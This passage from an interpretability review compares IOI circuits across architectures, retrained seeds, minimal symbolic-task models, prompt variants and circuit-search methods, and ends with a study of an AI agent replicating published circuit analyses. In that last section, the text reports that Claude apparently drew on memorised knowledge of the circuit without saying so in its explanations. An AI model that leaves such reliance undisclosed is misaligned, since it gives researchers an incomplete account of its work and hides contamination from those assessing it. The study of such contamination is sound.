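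Layer 39 also resembles the name movers, because its useful output goes to the last token. The researchers found a circuit with a version of edge attribution patching. When they cut layer 39's connections in that circuit at every position except the last, accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 83.8%. But one layer of Mamba is a much larger unit than a head, and layer 39 may perform the functions of both the S-inhibition heads and the name movers.

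How layer 39 excludes the repeated names is unknown. The repeated names might change *C_t* at the last token so that the layer reads out only the remaining name, similar to how S-inhibition acts on a name mover's query. Alternatively, the second mention of a name could write something into the state that cancels the first. Patching *C_t* and the state separately would help distinguish these explanations. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also do not establish what information moves between tokens before layer 39 or how later layers turn its output into a name.

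### Comparing roles instead of heads

Counting heads is a poor way to compare these models. GPT-2 small and CPM each use three heads for name moving and BLOOM uses eleven, while in Mamba a single layer seems to do something similar. In Qwen2.5, removing a head can mean disabling either its output or the keys and values it shares with other heads.

The usual descriptions of the roles refer to attention, so they don't transfer perfectly either. A more general description would specify which position the information comes from, where it goes, and how it changes the two names' scores. In these terms, a name mover carries the correct name to END and raises its score. S-inhibition carries information about the repeated name from S2 to END and makes the model less likely to copy that name. Both descriptions could be tested on part of a Mamba layer and might turn out to be false.

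Dahiya and Blondin's experiment on S2 already works this way, since it doesn't target any particular head. The same test would work on Qwen2.5, Gemma-3-4B and Mamba, and would show whether each model needs the second mention to choose the correct name. It could not distinguish S-inhibition from direct suppression of the repeated name, since both depend on S2. Researchers would have to trace the signal from S2 to either the copying step or the logits to tell them apart, using path patching or, for models without heads, an equivalent method.

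That distinction matters because suppression varies most between these models. GPT-2 small and CPM have the same architecture, but their suppressing heads have opposite effects on the task. The language of the training text could explain this difference, but so could the random seed, since each model was trained only once.

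## The same architecture trained again: random seeds and small models

To measure the random seed's effect, researchers have to train the same architecture on the same text several times. Comparisons between published models can't isolate that effect because they usually use only one training run of each model, as *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* does.

Attention heads form at very similar times in retrained copies of a model, but where they form varies more. There is little evidence about the IOI heads themselves, because the largest retraining study compares attention heads in general. Dahiya and Blondin found the early preference for the wrong name in all nine PolyPythias runs they tested, and different important late heads in the two Stanford GPT-2 runs, but they did not trace the whole circuit in each copy. Researchers have also trained tiny models only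 on IOI to see what the task alone requires. The smallest one needs only two heads and has no S-inhibition, but its version of the task is much easier than GPT-2's.

### Matching heads between copies

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 1,210 models from scratch in 26 configurations. Models with the same configuration differ only in their random seed. Twenty-four of the configurations were small transformers with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, half of them without MLPs. The researchers trained 50 copies of each on 2 billion tokens of web text. The other two were versions of GPT-2 small, with five copies of each trained on 9 billion tokens.

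Head numbers are arbitrary within a layer, so the researchers matched heads by where they attend. They ran 100 varied prompts through every copy and recorded each head's attention matrix, which lists how much attention each token pays to itself and to every earlier token. They then compared a head *h* in copy *m* with all the heads *h'* in the same layer of another copy *n*, kept the best match, and averaged the best matches over the other copies:

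$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{h'}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\!\big(A^{m}_{h}(p),\,A^{n}_{h'}(p)\big).$$

Here *N* is the number of copies, *P* is the set of prompts and *A* is an attention matrix written out as one long vector. A stability of 1 means every other copy has a head with an identical pattern.

Heads that do quite different things can still get a moderate similarity score on short prompts. For example, one head might always attend to the preceding token and another to the first token of the text. Their attention is identical at the first token, which can attend only to itself, and at the second, whose preceding token is the first. Their similarity on a prompt of *n* tokens is therefore 2/*n*, which is 0.4 for five tokens and 0.04 for fifty.

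This may partly explain why the study also found that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer. Bali and colleagues attribute the fall to greater variability in how tokens interact. But longer prompts may also just reveal differences that are hard to see with short ones.

### Which heads vary most

The middle layers were the least stable. In one model with 8 layers of 8 heads, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Across the configurations with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. In GPT-2 small, that range covers layers 4 to 8, which contain every induction head and every S-inhibition head in the IOI circuit. Deeper models also had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers.

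Allowing a head to match heads in any layer of the other copy raised the scores only slightly. For most heads, the best match was still in the same layer, although for heads in the middle layers it was more often in a neighbouring one. So the low scores aren't simply due to the same heads appearing in different layers.

Part of the pattern may come from how the matching works. Heads in the early and late layers also resembled the other heads in their own layer more closely. Good matches are easier to find when many heads are alike, and the formula lets several heads match the same one. A high score in the first layer might therefore mean that its heads are generic, rather than that each copy learned the same specialised heads. Requiring one-to-one matches, or subtracting the average similarity within a layer, would help distinguish these explanations.

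The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, also affected how stable the heads were. Bali and colleagues trained half of the configurations with Adam and half with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights a little at each step. AdamW made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without them, while the models' ability to predict text barely changed. Models that predict text about equally well can therefore have heads that match well or badly, depending on a setting that seems unrelated to circuits.

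The researchers suspect that unchecked growth of the weights causes some of the instability, because layers with larger query matrices tended to be less stable. Across the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, the correlation between query matrix size and stability was −0.51 with Adam and −0.82 with AdamW. With so few layers, the Adam correlation is not statistically significant. The eight two-layer configurations add little evidence, because a correlation computed from two points is always 1 or −1.

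They also removed one copy's heads one at a time to see which mattered most for predicting text. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more than others in the same layer. The correlations were small and noisy, but if the pattern holds up, it could make circuits harder to carry from one model to another.

### What head stability means for the IOI circuit

Bali and colleagues conclude that circuits are less universal than the similar performance of retrained models suggests, and that universality is a matter of degree. They warn that a circuit found in a single model may be a "stochastic artifact" unless it also appears in retrained copies.

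The warning is reasonable, but the study doesn't test any circuit. Its prompts are general text such as story openings, dialogue and recipes rather than IOI sentences. It also measures only where heads attend, not what they output. Two S-inhibition heads could behave identically on IOI prompts and still differ on a recipe, while a name mover and a negative name mover could have similar attention patterns.

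Matching single heads also misses functions that several heads share. If one S-inhibition head in one copy does what two heads do in another, neither of the two may match it well, even though both copies perform the step. Weak universality allows this kind of variation, so the results are mainly evidence against strong universality.

Results for the residual stream give some support to this reading. The researchers measured its stability by comparing which inputs two models represent as similar, and found it more stable across copies than the heads that write to it. Different sets of heads may be producing similar combined results. It is unclear how much more stable the residual stream is, because the researchers used a different measure for the heads.

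Bali and colleagues have released the weights of all their models, including the ten copies of GPT-2 small. Path patching on those ten would be the most direct test of whether S-inhibition persists across seeds. The copies were trained on 9 billion tokens and can probably do IOI, since Pythia models learned it after 2 to 8 billion, but that needs checking first.

### Same time, different place

The difference between timing and location is clearer in Trott's results on previous token heads, which appeared at about step 1,000 across Pythia seeds but not always in the same layer. He measured the heads' attention on sentences from ten English stories, and in the smallest model the timing was similar across the stories.

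The timing does agree across seeds, but less precisely than it appears to. Trott used 16 checkpoints, 12 of them at or before step 1,000. The next one is probably at step 10,000 (the paper lists step 1,000 twice). If attention jumped from zero to its final level all at once, two runs that jumped one checkpoint apart would still correlate at 0.86. Seeds of the same size agreed better than that, correlating at 0.99 on average, but the checkpoints are too sparse to show whether one run was a few hundred steps behind another.

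Rivière and Trott studied the smallest model, Pythia-14M, using all 154 checkpoints of its nine seeds. They measured attention from an ambiguous noun to the word that clarifies it, such as from "lamb" to "marinated". This attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every seed. The head that attended most to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

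Trott found the same split for previous token heads, but the two studies may well have picked out some of the same heads in the same nine models. In Rivière and Trott's sentences, the clarifying word always comes immediately before the noun, so a plain previous token head would score highly. Their result therefore strengthens the case for the timing more than it adds a second example of varying location.

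A head that attends to the preceding token can form at about the same time in different runs but in different locations. The runs share a batch size, a learning rate and the same kind of text, so attending to the preceding token probably starts to reduce the loss at about the same point in each. The random starting parameters then determine which head is closest to doing it. Once one head does it well, a second such head would reduce the loss much less, so training does little to push the others toward the same behaviour.

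All heads within a layer are equally good candidates for a role, but some roles restrict the choice of layer more than others. A previous token head needs little more than the order of the tokens, so it may work equally well in layer 3 or layer 4, as long as the heads that use its output come later. An S-inhibition head has to come after duplicate detection and before name moving, so its layer should vary less between seeds, unless the whole circuit shifts. Nobody has measured this for IOI. The two Stanford GPT-2 runs fit the idea, since their important late heads, 10.10 and 10.7, are in the same layer, but one pair of models is very little evidence.

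Trott also found that larger models formed previous token heads slightly earlier and that their best heads reached higher scores. Some of this may be a selection effect, because Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-14M has 24. The highest of 384 scores will tend to rise sooner and further than the highest of 24, even if the typical head develops at the same rate. When he divided attention to the preceding token by each token's attention to itself, the results for timing held but the results for location changed.

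### The smallest model that solves the task

All of these models learned from natural text, but Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models only on a symbolic version of IOI. Each sequence contains a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a second marker. At the second marker, the model has to output the name that appears only once, so "John Mary John" should give "Mary" and "John Mary Mary" should give "John". There are six names and 60 possible sequences. The models have no MLPs, and their residual stream has eight dimensions.

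A model with one layer and one head failed, giving each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. A one-layer model with two heads and the same number of parameters got every sequence right.

A short calculation shows why one head isn't enough. Suppose that it pays a third of its attention to each name in "John Mary John" and changes a name's score by *c* times the attention that name receives. John gets 2*c*/3, Mary gets *c*/3, and a name that doesn't occur gets 0. If *c* is positive John wins, and if *c* is negative an absent name wins. Mary is always in between. (With a negative *c* the head would still rank Mary above John, so by the usual logit difference it would appear to have solved the task.)

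The problem becomes easy with two heads. One head can add 1 to the scores of the names in the first two positions, while the other subtracts 1 from the score of the name in the third. John ends at 0, Mary at 1, and the absent names at 0. This solution works without checking whether two names match, because the third name is always the repeated one.

The trained model comes close to this. One head, which I will call the adding head, attends to the first two names and is better described by its output, which is roughly their sum.

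The other, the contrasting head, writes roughly the correct name minus the repeated one. Adding the two outputs cancels the repeated name and reinforces the correct one. Adhikari acknowledges that the division isn't clean, because the contrasting head also writes partly in the direction of the sum of the two names.

The model relies heavily on position. When Adhikari gave all the names the same averaged vector, the adding head's attention pattern stayed the same and the contrasting head attended mainly to the third name's position. A model trained without position information reached only about 70% accuracy.

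Adhikari also describes the contrasting head as attending to whichever of the first two names doesn't repeat. In a one-layer model this can be true only on average, because no earlier layer has compared the names. The ratio between the head's attention to the first "John" and its attention to the first "Mary" therefore has to be the same in "John Mary John" and "John Mary Mary".

### Do the roles from GPT-2 appear?

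| Step in GPT-2 small | One layer, two heads | Two layers, one head each |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated name at S2 | No separate step | The first-layer head attends differently from S2 depending on which name repeats |
| S-inhibition heads steer the name movers | Impossible, since no later head exists | The second-layer head's query depends on the first layer |
| Name movers copy the correct name | The adding head copies both names | The second-layer head reads information gathered at S2 |

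The adding head resembles a name mover that no other head steers away from the repeated name. The contrasting head is more like the heads that directly lower the repeated name's score, such as 19.1 in GPT-2 medium and 8.9 in Pythia-160M, than like an S-inhibition head. S-inhibition needs at least two layers, so its absence from this one-layer model isn't a finding about training.

The two-layer model is the fairer test because it could have solved the task the same way as the one-layer model, without using the connection between its layers. Instead, it uses that connection. When Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from each input of the second-layer head in turn, accuracy fell by about 100 percentage points for the query, 93 for the value and 27 for the key. GPT-2 small also relies on query and value connections.

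The resemblance may end there. At S2, the first-layer head apparently attends more to the name that doesn't repeat, whereas GPT-2's duplicate token heads attend to the one that does. The second-layer head attends strongly to S2, so the model may look up the other name at S2 and copy it from there, without suppressing anything. The drop of 100 points means the model was wrong every time, which is worse than guessing, so the subtraction probably did more than remove information.

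### Is the circuit forced by the task?

Adhikari argues that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complex than a task requires because the same heads have to serve many tasks. This could plausibly apply to IOI. Always making the most recent name less likely works in the symbolic task, but in ordinary text that name is often the right continuation. A model of ordinary text therefore needs a condition for when to make it less likely, and repetition of the name is a useful one.

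But the experiment changed two things at once, because the models trained only on IOI and on a far simpler version of it, with every name in a fixed position and no other words. Each training batch contained all 60 sequences, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model would handle a new pair of names. Adhikari leaves open how much more varied the sentences would have to be before two heads are no longer enough, and doesn't report whether other random seeds lead to the same division of work.

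The small models show that choosing the name that occurs once doesn't require S-inhibition. S-inhibition could therefore recur in GPT-2, Pythia, BLOOM and CPM because they were all trained on natural text, or because IOI is harder in full sentences. Training a small model of several layers only on IOI sentences with varied wording would separate these explanations. If S-inhibition formed there, pretraining on other text would not be necessary for it. That model could be compared with the small transformers that Dahiya and Blondin trained on Wikipedia with different shares of IOI sentences, since some of those transformers learned the task well.

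## The same model analysed again with other prompts, measures and methods

Two analyses of the same model can disagree. An apparent difference between two models therefore means little if two analyses of either one differ just as much.

GPT-2 small uses much the same heads for IOI when researchers change the prompts. Published scores for the circuit vary far more, from 57% to 99.5% on nominally the same measure. In newer models, two automated methods applied to the same task and model mostly identify different components.

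### How well does GPT-2 small do the task?

Some studies report lower accuracy for GPT-2 small than the original study did. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) report 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, and Xu reports 57%.

| Study | Prompts | Prompt ends with | What counts as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100,000 from 15 templates | "to" | Correct name ahead of repeated name | 99.3% |
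| *The Same But Different* | English IOI templates | "to" | Correct name ahead of repeated name | 99.5% |
| *The Same But Different* | English IOI templates | "to" | Correct name is the top prediction | 97.5% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 300 from 4 templates | "to" | First word the model writes is the correct name | 79.7% |
| Xu | 500 from 1 template | "to", perhaps with a space after it | Correct name ahead of repeated name | 57% |
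| Xu | 500 from 1 template | "to", perhaps with a space after it | Correct name is the top prediction | 13% |

GPT-2 small's accuracy of 79.7% is probably due to a stricter measure and to prompts in which someone hands over "the keys". Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write three tokens and counted the answer as right only if the first word was the correct name. A model that continued with "the" would fail, even if it ranked the correct name far above the other name. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. On those 255, its accuracy was 92.5%.

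"The keys to" is often followed by "the car" or "the house", so the model may well have output "the" after "gave the keys to". This explanation is an inference, and comparing the two names' logits on those 45 prompts would test it.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi say their result falls within the range Wang and colleagues reported, but it is far below the original figure. The original templates also introduce every object with "a", so "the keys" would not fit them.

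The same study used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause of the failures inside the model. This tool breaks a model's internal vector into thousands of features, few of which are active at once, and researchers can often interpret them. Of 24,576 features at layer 8, the best single indicator of failure was one labelled "cryptographic keys". But removing this feature did not help, and the model got 2 of the 45 keys prompts right, compared with 3 before.

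Moghadasi and Ghaderi then repeated the analysis on five random samples of prompts. The behaviour replicated much better than the internal explanation for it. The failure rate on the keys prompts stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but the "cryptographic keys" feature ranked first in only one sample.

Xu's 57% is only a little better than guessing, and it is harder to explain because it uses the same measure as the original 99.3%. One possible cause is that Xu prints the IOI template with a space after "to". GPT-2's tokenizer normally attaches a space to the word that follows, so a separate space at the end would make the prompt unusual for the model. But Xu's three larger models did well on the same template, and their tokenizers handle spaces in much the same way. The space may also appear only in the printed template and not in the prompts Xu used.

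Another possibility, also an inference, is that Xu tested a retrained copy of GPT-2 small. Xu's wider method follows heads through saved training checkpoints, which OpenAI did not release for GPT-2. A copy with less training could do poorly on IOI despite having the same 124 million parameters. Running OpenAI's model on Xu's prompts, with and without the space, would help show which explanation is right.

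Two other studies found that OpenAI's GPT-2 small almost always prefers the correct name. Xu's conclusion that the model is too small for the task therefore doesn't follow from the 57%, whatever caused that result.

### Sentences in which both names repeat

The original algorithm rules out any name that repeats, so it gives no answer when both names do. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested GPT-2 small on such prompts. They inserted "Mary was happy" between the two clauses of the usual sentence, so that "John" and "Mary" each appeared twice. In a second version they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so that "Mary" appeared three times but was still the right answer.

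They measured the logit difference on 200 prompts of each kind, first for the whole model and then for the original circuit with everything else knocked out. They later added connections to the circuit.

| Prompts | Whole model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name once | 3.484 | 3.119 | Not applicable |
| Correct name twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Correct name three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

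The whole model does worse when the correct name repeats, though on average it still scores that name above the other one. The original circuit does better than the whole model on these prompts, even though it should fail on them.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the averages that replace everything outside the circuit during the test. The original circuit detects the second "John" but not a second "Mary", because ordinary prompts don't have one. The averaging therefore removes the evidence that "Mary" repeats and keeps the evidence that "John" does, which steers the circuit towards the correct answer, "Mary". They call this effect "S2 hacking".

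The attention patterns support this explanation. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the whole model, but in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much. Duplicate token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 shift in the same direction.

A circuit can perform well on new prompts for a reason that doesn't apply to the model. Comparing the circuit's score with the model's shows this. On prompts with three mentions of "Mary", for example, the circuit's logit difference was 2.6 times the model's.

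S2 hacking doesn't explain why the whole model still tends to choose correctly. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to the second "John" even in these prompts, so something besides repetition must direct their attention. Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous token head 2.2 helps determine which repeated name the model suppresses. This head favours whichever name came first, and the model does better when the correct name comes first. They base this on the head's attention pattern and its effect in path patching, and leave a fuller study to future work. The S-inhibition heads might also favour the most recent name, which is always "John" in these prompts.

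They repeated the path patching on the new prompts. The same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects, and no new name mover stood out. Their circuit for the first version has the original 110 connections plus 10 from the second "Mary", and their circuit for the second version adds 20 instead of 10. Both circuits use all 26 original heads.

This is good evidence that the main roles are not specific to the original templates. But the complete reuse is partly a result of the procedure, because the researchers started with the original circuit and added to it. The extra connections also improve the fit unevenly. When "Mary" appears twice, the original circuit overshoots the model's logit difference by 0.60 and the extended circuit undershoots it by 0.50. When the name appears three times, the error shrinks from 1.95 to 0.25.

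Even similar prompts can give noticeably different scores. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" and measured a logit difference of 1.23, while Nainani and colleagues measured 2.118. Nainani and colleagues also report that the model chooses the correct name about 89% of the time. That figure seems to be the logit difference converted to a probability, not a count of correct answers. A logit difference of 2.118 makes the correct name 8.3 times as probable as the other, which gives it a probability of 89% if those are the only two options. Wang and colleagues counted correct answers and found that the model was right on 76.6% of prompts.

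Researchers who want to compare another model with GPT-2 small on these adversarial prompts should therefore use identical sentences and report both measures.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Path patching results are averages over many prompts, so they can hide differences between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Franco and colleagues (2026) that traced IOI circuits for single prompts in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The circuits grouped into families according to the wording of the template. A name mover could have the same general role in two templates but carry quite different internal signals.

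If this is right, a study that uses one template, like Xu's, may find the circuit for only one family of prompts. Two studies of the same model could then disagree only because they used different sentences.

Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues tested this on a simpler task, in which the model reads a random sequence such as A B C D, then some other tokens, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the Pile, Pythia's training text. They extracted 75 circuits, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, five Pythia sizes from 70M to 1.4B, and three repetitions of each combination.

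The search method ACDC starts with every connection in the model. It tests them one at a time, replacing the value a connection carries with its value from a corrupted prompt, and discards the connection if the model's predictions barely change.

The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and contained different connections. But connections found for only one frequency band generally helped on the other bands too. In every model above 70M parameters, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within the same band produced different circuits that worked equally well. The researchers call this "phantom specialization".

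Redundancy could produce this result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model needs six particular connections and one from each of four interchangeable pairs. Every search keeps ten connections, but small differences in the prompts determine which member of each pair it keeps. If the choices are random, two searches will keep the same member in two of the four pairs on average. Searches that match on two pairs share eight of the twelve connections found in either circuit, an overlap of 0.67, even though the model is the same.

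The finding could have arisen because the tests were too weak to detect real differences. To check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that copying and answering from memory used different components, and the tests correctly found differences in both the circuits and their functions. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement in Pythia gave results similar to those from the copying task.

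It is not yet known whether the IOI families are also phantoms. Changing a template can reorder the names, which is a bigger change than using rarer words. According to Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues did not test whether one family's circuit works on another family's prompts. That test would show whether the families use different mechanisms or only different redundant connections.

The result also depends on which connections researchers keep when they evaluate a circuit. They can keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, or only the connections that the search selected. Keeping every outgoing connection raised apparent accuracy on the copying task by as much as 85 percentage points. Wang and colleagues kept whole heads when they measured their circuit's faithfulness at 87%, so that figure is better evidence for the list of heads than for the exact connections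 between them.

### The search method can matter more than the task

Li and Subramani also measured how much circuits vary from prompt to prompt on their six tasks, which include IOI. Their models come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks with the highest scores. A component belonged to the task's circuit, *S*, if it was in at least half of the single-prompt circuits, *C_i*. They defined reuse as

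$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|},$$

where *n* is the number of prompts. For example, if one prompt's circuit has 20 components and 17 of them are in the task's circuit, reuse for that prompt is 85%.

With EAP-IG, the median reuse across tasks and models was 88.6%, which suggests that models use mostly the same components for different prompts within a task. But average reuse fell to 38.5% under a stricter cutoff that required a component to appear in every prompt's circuit.

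In the Gemma models, some of this consistency was almost inevitable. On average, more than 93% of the components in their EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. These models have 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit with 10% of their components has about 23 components. Two circuits of 23 MLP blocks would have to share at least 20 of them, whatever the prompt or task, so high reuse in these models doesn't show that the search found anything about IOI.

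The researchers also repeated the search with relevance patching, which replaces EAP-IG's gradients with a different rule for passing credit backwards through the layers. For the same model and task, the two methods' circuits overlapped by only 0.23. That is more than the overlap of about 0.05 expected between two random selections of 10%, but well below the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

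Differences in method are a serious problem for comparisons between models. If one study uses EAP-IG on Pythia and another uses relevance patching on Qwen, a low overlap in the types or depths of components may come entirely from the methods. Even when studies use the same method, researchers need to know how much its results vary within each model.

When Li and Subramani selected individual neurons inside the MLP blocks instead of whole components, median reuse under EAP-IG was only 3.9%, but the circuits were much more specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons did. With whole components, the difference was 0.7 points.

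IOI was the exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This fits the original account, in which attention heads perform most of the computation. MLPs still contribute, however. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues could knock out any single MLP after the first with little harm, but knocking out all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

The low agreement Li and Subramani found between methods may not apply to the original circuit, because they did not test GPT-2 or use path patching. Nainani and colleagues recovered the circuit's main heads, but they used path patching, as the original study did, and knew what to look for. In a stricter test, researchers who didn't know the published heads would analyse the model.

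### What AI agents recover

Haklay and colleagues had an AI agent redo six published circuit analyses, including those of IOI in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and of Colored Objects in GPT-2 medium. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model.

The researchers gave the agent the list of components in each circuit, so it only had to explain what each one does. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the list had 18 heads, which matches the original circuit without its eight backup name movers. The agent could inspect attention patterns, patch in a component's output from another prompt, and convert that output into scores for words. It proposed hypotheses and wrote new prompts to test them, using an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 judged which published role each explanation matched.

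The agent recovered many of the published roles but usually not all of them. A simpler system, in which Claude read one fixed set of experimental results and answered once, did about as well, so designing its own experiments added little or nothing to the agent's score.

The results also varied between runs. On the weight-swapping test, the simpler system's best grouping for GPT-2 small scored 0.21, the same as the published grouping, but the system's average was −0.08. Judging the system by its best run would make it look much more reliable than it was.

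A high score might also come from memory. When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed most of the heads and their roles. It got all the name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and previous token heads right. It also listed the three duplicate token heads, but wrongly included heads 1.4 and 2.2 with them. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of knowing the circuit too.

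Readers might not be able to tell from Claude's explanations that it recognised the task. Claude didn't mention this, and most of the explanations avoided the published terms. It also failed to reproduce the published analysis perfectly, even though it could recite much of it.

To separate memory from reasoning, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy fell substantially once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. If Claude had relied only on memory, the shuffling should have made little difference. Below 70%, accuracy barely changed. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible. For example, a head that puts 80% of its attention on "Mary" would still put at least 40% there if half the mixture were random.

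The published labels may be wrong as well. Besides the label of head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, Haklay and colleagues questioned those of several heads in a LLaMA-7B circuit for tracking objects. An agent loses points if it describes a mislabelled head more accurately than the original paper did. The agent's ability could therefore be higher or lower than its score suggests, since bad labels can lower the score and memory can raise it.

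Newer models may be better at designing experiments, but they have probably also been trained on more papers about the IOI circuit. A fairer test would use the copies of GPT-2 small that Bali and colleagues retrained, where the published head numbers don't apply. Researchers would still need to establish the heads' roles independently, ideally before running the agent.
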